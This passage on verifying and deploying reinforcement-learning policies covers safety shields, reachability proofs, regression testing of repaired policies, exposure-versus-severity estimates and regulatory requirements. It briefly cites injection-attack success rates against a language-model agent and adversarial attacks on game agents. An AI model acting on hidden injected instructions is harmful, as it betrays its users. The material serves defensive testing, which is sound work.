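A shield is a stricter form of monitor. It checks each proposed action against a formal rule, such as "never collide", and replaces any that would break it. An algorithm can generate the shield from the rule and a model of the environment. In Particle World, a shield prevented every collision but made episodes take 31 to 40 times as long to compute, even though it overrode only 5 to 11 percent of actions.

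Corsi and colleagues avoid many of these checks by proving in advance where the policy is safe:

1. ε-ProVe splits the input domain into boxes and uses sampling to label each as probably safe or unsafe.
2. Marabou verifies the boxes labelled safe. If it finds a counterexample in one, that box becomes unsafe.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe boxes, of which there were about 60,000 on average in Particle World, into a shorter list. The merged boxes may include some safe inputs, which only causes unnecessary checks.
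4. A solver can turn the list into a compact logical formula.
5. At run time, the program looks up each input in the list and runs the shield only if the input lies in an unsafe box.

The guarantee depends on the second step, so a box where Marabou times out would also have to count as unsafe. Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy in Particle World, and the other steps took minutes. The fourth step ran slightly slower than the plain list, so the results below exclude it.

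| Task | Share of steps with the shield on | Computing time, full shield | Computing time, guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29 to 45% | 31 to 40 times | 13 to 22 times |
| Robot navigation | 1 to 62% | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

Across five policies in each environment, the guided shield saved 41 to 65 percent of the full shield's computing time in Particle World and 21 to 71 percent in navigation. The navigation experiment skipped the Marabou step to save time, so it has no proof of safety. The Particle World policies had a proof of safety, but still took at least 13 times as long to run as the same policies without a shield.

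A shield can only enforce written rules, and it needs an accurate model of what each action will do. It also relies on the observation, so it won't stop the robot from driving into an obstacle that a faulty sensor misses. The replacement action is safe under the rule but not necessarily good for the task. In Particle World, the unshielded agents rarely collided, but the shield overrode so many actions that most of those actions would not have led to an immediate collision. A tester should therefore compare both success rates and collisions with and without the shield.

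### Testing the repaired policy

A repaired policy needs a new attack aimed at it, a new check of every property, and a regression test on ordinary episodes. Rerunning the old counterexamples can catch a repair that failed outright, but passing them is weak evidence that the repair worked. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified defences, similarly describes defences across machine learning as responding to specific attacks and rarely resisting other kinds.

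The new search should include a method that supplied no failures for the repair. Running MDPFuzz would have exposed the problem with the QDFuzz repair. CureFuzz would have been a poor choice, because it found about 800 failures after every repair, good or bad. With a trained adversary, the tester should try several starting points and report the computation used. In the nine-round defence, KataGo seemed fairly robust after rounds five, six and eight, but the final adversary beat all three versions. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

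Attackers may also target the repair itself. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) had AI coding agents write attacks and defences for a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot over eight generations. In the fifth and sixth generations, the attackers shifted towards attacking the new defence. The study ran only one series per robot, so it can't show how often attackers make this shift. For the humanoid, it also ran each attack without the defence, to exclude attacks that never worked from the score, and the defence without an attack, to check whether the defence disrupts the task by itself. Both controls would be useful for testing a shield.

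Verification has to cover every property, including those that held before the repair. If the repaired policy runs with a guided shield, the tester must also recompute the list of unsafe boxes. Using the old list would leave the shield off in any region that the repair made unsafe.

For the regression test, the tester should run the old and new policies from the same ordinary starts and separately count the starts where only the new policy fails. A thousand starts are too few to detect small changes. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1.6 to 1.9 percent with 80 percent reliability takes about 30,000 starts per policy if the two samples are independent. At the speed of Kang and colleagues' random tests, simulating these would take less than an hour per policy. If the new policy fails the test and the tester retrains it, the next test should use fresh starts.

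## Deciding whether the evidence supports deployment

Repair rarely removes every adversarial region, so someone has to decide whether the remaining ones are acceptable. For each region, they need to know whether the running system can reach it and how often it does. They also need to know whether the agent can recover from a wrong decision there, how bad the outcome is if it can't, and whether anyone could steer the agent there on purpose. Checking single decisions isn't enough to answer any of these questions, because the answers also depend on how the environment responds.

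### Harmless mistakes and harmful sequences

A robot that turns towards a wall two metres away has made a wrong decision, but it may have dozens more chances to turn back. If the policy chooses correctly everywhere around the bad region, the robot loses a second or two.

A policy can also obey a safety rule on every input and still cause a crash. Suppose the rule requires a car to brake whenever an obstacle is within 10 metres. At 12 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second each second, the car needs 14.4 metres to stop. If it starts braking at 10 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 6.6 metres per second. The car needed to slow down earlier, which the rule didn't require.

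### Following sets of states through time

Closed-loop analysis deals with both cases by tracking every state the system could be in. The method of Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, works as follows:

1. Start with a set of possible states, such as all positions within half a metre of a doorway.
2. Add the sensor noise to get every observation the policy could receive.
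3. Bound the policy's actions over those observations, using the same kind of straight-line bounds as a verifier for single decisions.
4. Use the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every possible next state.
5. Repeat from that set until the time limit.

If none of these sets overlaps a forbidden area, no starting state in the first set can lead to a failure within the time limit. If the last set also lies inside the goal, the policy reaches the goal from every starting state in the first set.

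The exact set of states that a system controlled by a neural network can reach is too hard to compute, so the computed set is larger than the true one. An overlap between the computed set and the forbidden area therefore does not prove that the system is unsafe. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) describe a tool that returns "proven" or "unknown". They note that it returns "unknown" both for unsafe systems and for safe ones whose computed sets are too large.

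A tester can use this calculation for three of the five questions. To find out whether the system can reach an adversarial region, the tester treats the region as the forbidden area. To check recovery, the tester starts the calculation inside the region and checks whether the result includes any collisions. If the calculation allows any disturbance within stated limits, a proof also covers an adversary who stays within those limits.

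The analysis can also start from a failure and work backwards. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes both directions and notes that established packages such as CORA and JuliaReach now handle neural networks. Everett and colleagues distinguish two groups of states, those where some permitted action leads to the target set and those where the policy's own action does. If the target set consists of collisions, the second group contains the states from which the policy crashes. Some of those crashes are unavoidable, but a different policy could avoid the rest.

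Everett and colleagues compute a set that lies inside the true set of states that reach a target. This works when the target is a goal, because every state in the computed set is certain to reach it. When the target is a collision, the tester needs a set that contains every dangerous state, and *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) provides a method for computing one.

### Why the bounds loosen with time

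Suppose a robot is x metres from the centre of a corridor and its policy moves it back by half that distance at each step. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step, and the range keeps halving. An analysis that bounds the policy's output separately from the robot's position uses only the fact that the correction is between −0.5 and 0.5. It has to allow for a robot at 1 that moves a further 0.5 outwards, so its bound on the distance from the centre grows to 1.5 metres after one step and 2.25 after two. If the walls are 2 metres from the centre, the proof fails at the second step, although the robot is safe.

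Keeping track of the link between position and action avoids this error, but the shape of the sets causes another, which engineers call the wrapping effect. Suppose the true set is a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step, and the program stores only upright boxes. Each time, the program turns its stored box and encloses it in the smallest upright box that fits, which is √2 times as wide. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide.

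Everett and colleagues measured the first problem on a simple simulated mass that a network pushes back and forth. The error in the table shows how much too large the computed sets are.

| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and motion analysed separately | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| Analysed together with linear bounds | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Same, with the starting set split into 16 | 0.263 s | 34 |
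| Analysed together with a slower, tighter method | 42.6 s | 207 |

Splitting works well here because the system has only two state variables.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured how the error builds up. They simulated a rover that steers towards a goal behind a round obstacle using an imprecise position estimate. They then computed the set of states from which it might crash, using both NNV 2.0, a popular set-based tool, and their own method, which works backwards over a grid of states to find the worst outcome from each. NNV's set had 1.86 times the volume of theirs for a horizon of 0.5 seconds, and 3.17 times for 2.5 seconds. However, the grid method is only practical for a few variables, because at 100 points per variable, three variables need a million grid points and ten would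 need 10²⁰.

Newer methods reduce the error but don't remove it. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes bounding several steps in one calculation, so the program doesn't add a new error at each step. Xie and Alanwar replace the usual Taylor approximation, which is most accurate at the centre of a set, with one fitted to the whole set. For one standard test function, the Taylor version gave a range 30 million times the true width, and theirs gave one 1.3 times the true width. They report that their approximation turned some "unknown" results into proofs. Its advantage is largest for controllers that switch smoothly but sharply between modes, and it has none when the equations of motion are polynomials.

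Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, made the reachability calculation fast enough for a robot to use while planning, and tested it on systems with up to 72 dimensions. They also train networks to keep the computed sets small, but acknowledge that errors can still accumulate over long horizons. Marzari and colleagues note that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, so it's hard to tell from published results which tool would do best on a new robot.

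### What a closed-loop proof assumes

A closed-loop proof applies to a model of the environment, and the model may be wrong. Shen and Chou's method accepts equations of motion that a network learned from data, and the proof then covers the learned equations. Xie and Alanwar's proofs cover the system at fixed time steps, and covering the times in between takes another calculation. A tester can allow for some model error by adding a disturbance, but this makes the sets larger and a proof less likely.

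Reachability analysis also needs a model of the sensors, because an adversarial region is a set of observations, such as lidar readings, while the analysis works with states, such as positions and speeds. To connect the two for a navigation robot, the tester has to specify where the walls are. A proof for one building therefore does not apply to another, which is a problem for a robot meant to navigate without a map.

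A small change in the assumed sensor errors can change whether a controller is found safe, as Lin, Pinto and Bansal's aircraft example shows. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple controller steers it along a runway at 5 metres per second. They measured the network's errors on test images and computed whether the worst errors in a given range could push the aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds. They proved the controller safe for a range that covered 99.68 percent of the observed errors. With a range that covered 99.7 percent, the original controller was no longer safe, although controllers with other settings were.

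The remaining 0.32 percent matters because the aircraft takes many images. If it took ten per second and the errors were independent, a 20-second run would have a 47 percent chance of including at least one error outside the proven range. One such error probably wouldn't cause an accident, since the controller could correct it on the next image, but the proof wouldn't apply to nearly half the runs.

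Random simulation would not have been a good substitute. In a related experiment, Lin, Pinto and Bansal simulated a rover 10,000 times from each starting state with random position errors. The simulations missed many states from which the worst errors cause a crash, probably because random errors tend to cancel out. The estimates had settled after about a tenth of the runs, so a tester who stopped at that point would have had no warning of the missed states.

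### Combining exposure and severity

For most policies a tester can't prove that a region is unreachable, and has to estimate how much it adds to the failure rate. If e is the share of episodes that start near the region, then

overall failure rate = e × (failure rate near the region) + (1 − e) × (failure rate elsewhere).

One of the navigation policies that Corsi and colleagues tested collided in 1 percent of ordinary episodes and in 20 percent of those that started near its own violating inputs. If 5 percent of episodes start there, the overall rate is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.95 percent. The region nearly doubles the collision rate. (This treats the ordinary 1 percent as the rate elsewhere, which is slightly too high if some ordinary episodes also started near the region.)

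An attacker who can choose where the robot starts will choose the adversarial region every time, which makes the collision rate 20 percent. But the attacker has to know where this policy's region is. When Corsi and colleagues started the same policy near another policy's violating inputs, it collided in only 3 percent of episodes.

The formula also gives the largest share of episodes that can start near the region, which is 2.6 percent if the operator can accept a collision rate of 1.5 percent. The operator can estimate the actual share from logs of the building where the robot will work. If none of 500 logged episodes started near the region, the 3/N rule puts the share below 0.6 percent and the overall collision rate below about 1.1 percent, provided the two measured collision rates are accurate.

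Severity can change which regions deserve attention first. Suppose a robot enters one region in 5 percent of episodes and another in 0.01 percent, and fails in a fifth of the episodes in which it enters either. A failure in the first region costs €100 in scratched furniture, and one in the second costs €1 million because the robot falls down a staircase onto someone. The expected cost per episode is €1 for the first region and €20 for the second. When people can get hurt, I would not base the decision on expected cost alone, because the average can be low even if a failure seriously injures someone.

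 An operator can instead set a separate limit on the probability of injury and apply the cost calculation only to property damage.

### Do inputs that almost never occur matter?

A developer may object, with good evidence, that many adversarial inputs never occur in operation. All 25 Jumping World agents had adversarial regions, but none collided in testing, and the position noise in that task is artificial. The engineers behind the ACAS Xu aircraft networks judged 35 counterexamples acceptable. Working on inputs like these takes time away from failures that happen every week.

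Corsi and colleagues found that the Jumping World agents can collide and that ordinary tests missed this. Their data do not support their stronger conclusion that the agents were not safe to deploy. Whether an agent is safe to deploy depends on how often it would encounter the inputs that cause collisions and how severe those collisions would be, and they did not measure either for any real use.

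There are three replies to the objection, each based on a way exposure can rise. First, conditions change. If the navigation robot moves to a building where half of its episodes start near the region, its collision rate rises from 1.95 to 10.5 percent with no change to the policy.

Whether the evidence is sufficient also depends on how many times the policy will run. A thousand robots that each make ten decisions per second for eight hours make 288 million decisions a day. If one decision in a million falls in the adversarial region, that is 288 a day, but a one-hour test of one robot would most likely include none.

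The third reply is that an opponent can deliberately steer a policy into rare inputs, and the Go results are the best evidence for this. Ring-shaped groups are very rare in normal play, but an opponent who knew the attack could produce one in almost every game.

The objection is strongest for a slow robot in a fenced area with a fixed layout, where only trained staff can enter and a collision does little damage. The operator can log the robot's actual observations and show that they stay away from the known adversarial regions. The objection is weak for cars on public roads and for products that customers will use in thousands of different buildings. It is weakest where an opponent gains from a failure and can try repeatedly, as with online games played for money or language-model agents that read web pages written by strangers.

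### What each kind of system can support

| System | Evidence available today | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Small controller with a known model | Proofs for single decisions, maps of violating regions, closed-loop proofs over short horizons | No failure from these starts within this time, if the model and noise limits hold |
| Large policy in simulation | Failure-rate estimates, fuzzing, trained adversaries, proofs around selected inputs | Failure rate below a stated limit for this distribution of starts, plus the failures that a stated search found |
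| Game-playing agent | Match results, trained opponents, consistency checks | Resistance to the opponents tried, with the computation each one used |
| Agent built on a language model | Scenario tests, attacks with repeated attempts, forecasts of rare answers | Failure rate on these tasks and against attackers with this many attempts |

Only the first row includes a proof about whole episodes. In the other rows, whether a search finds a failure depends on the search as well as the policy, so the claim has to include how thoroughly the tester searched.

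Some developers already publish more than an average score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), a language model, reports that hidden malicious instructions succeeded about 5 percent of the time with one attempt and about a third of the time with ten. The ten-attempt figure is more useful to anyone whose agent will face a persistent attacker. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, publishes crash rates by severity and compares them with estimates for human drivers. These figures cover conditions that the developer tested or drove in, and don't rule out a rare failure elsewhere.

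### What rules and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Where appropriate, their security measures must also address inputs designed to make the model make mistakes. The article sets no numerical limit on failures and doesn't require formal proof.

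These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 15 also doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety regulations.

For aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which the system will operate, and to verify that the trained model is stable across them and robust in adverse conditions. This is close to choosing an input domain and checking properties over it. But the guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA left reinforcement learning for later, so a developer of a reinforcement-learning policy can use the guidance's structure but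 can't claim to meet it.

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods, and Part 2 (2023) explains how to choose and apply formal methods. Both leave the developer or regulator to decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer could carefully apply them to a policy's individual decisions and still not know whether the closed loop is safe.

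### What an evaluation report should contain

A reader should be able to work out from the report what the tester checked, how hard they looked and which conclusions depend on assumptions. It should contain:

- **The exact system.** The version of the weights, any shield or monitor, and the settings that affect decisions, such as the amount of search.
- **The intended use.** Where the system will run, how many copies, for how long, and who might want it to fail.
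- **The definition of failure.** Every property and bad outcome, the input domain for each, and the reasons for the noise ranges.
- **Ordinary performance.** Mean return, success rate and failure rate by severity, with the number of independent episodes and confidence limits.
- **Searches.** Each method, its computation and number of attempts, and all failures found, including any search that found none.
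- **Proofs.** The properties proved, violated and undecided, with the time limit and any assumptions about the environment. Undecided queries must not count as passes.
- **Remaining regions.** The size and location of each, the failure rate near it, and whether the agent can recover.
- **Exposure.** How often the system is likely to enter each region, the logs behind that estimate, and a separate figure for an attacker who can choose the situation.
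- **Repairs.** What changed, which new failures appeared, and the results of attacks aimed at the repaired system.
- **Conditions for withdrawal.** The changes in use, new attacks or observed failure rates that would require a new evaluation or a shutdown, and the person responsible for acting on them.
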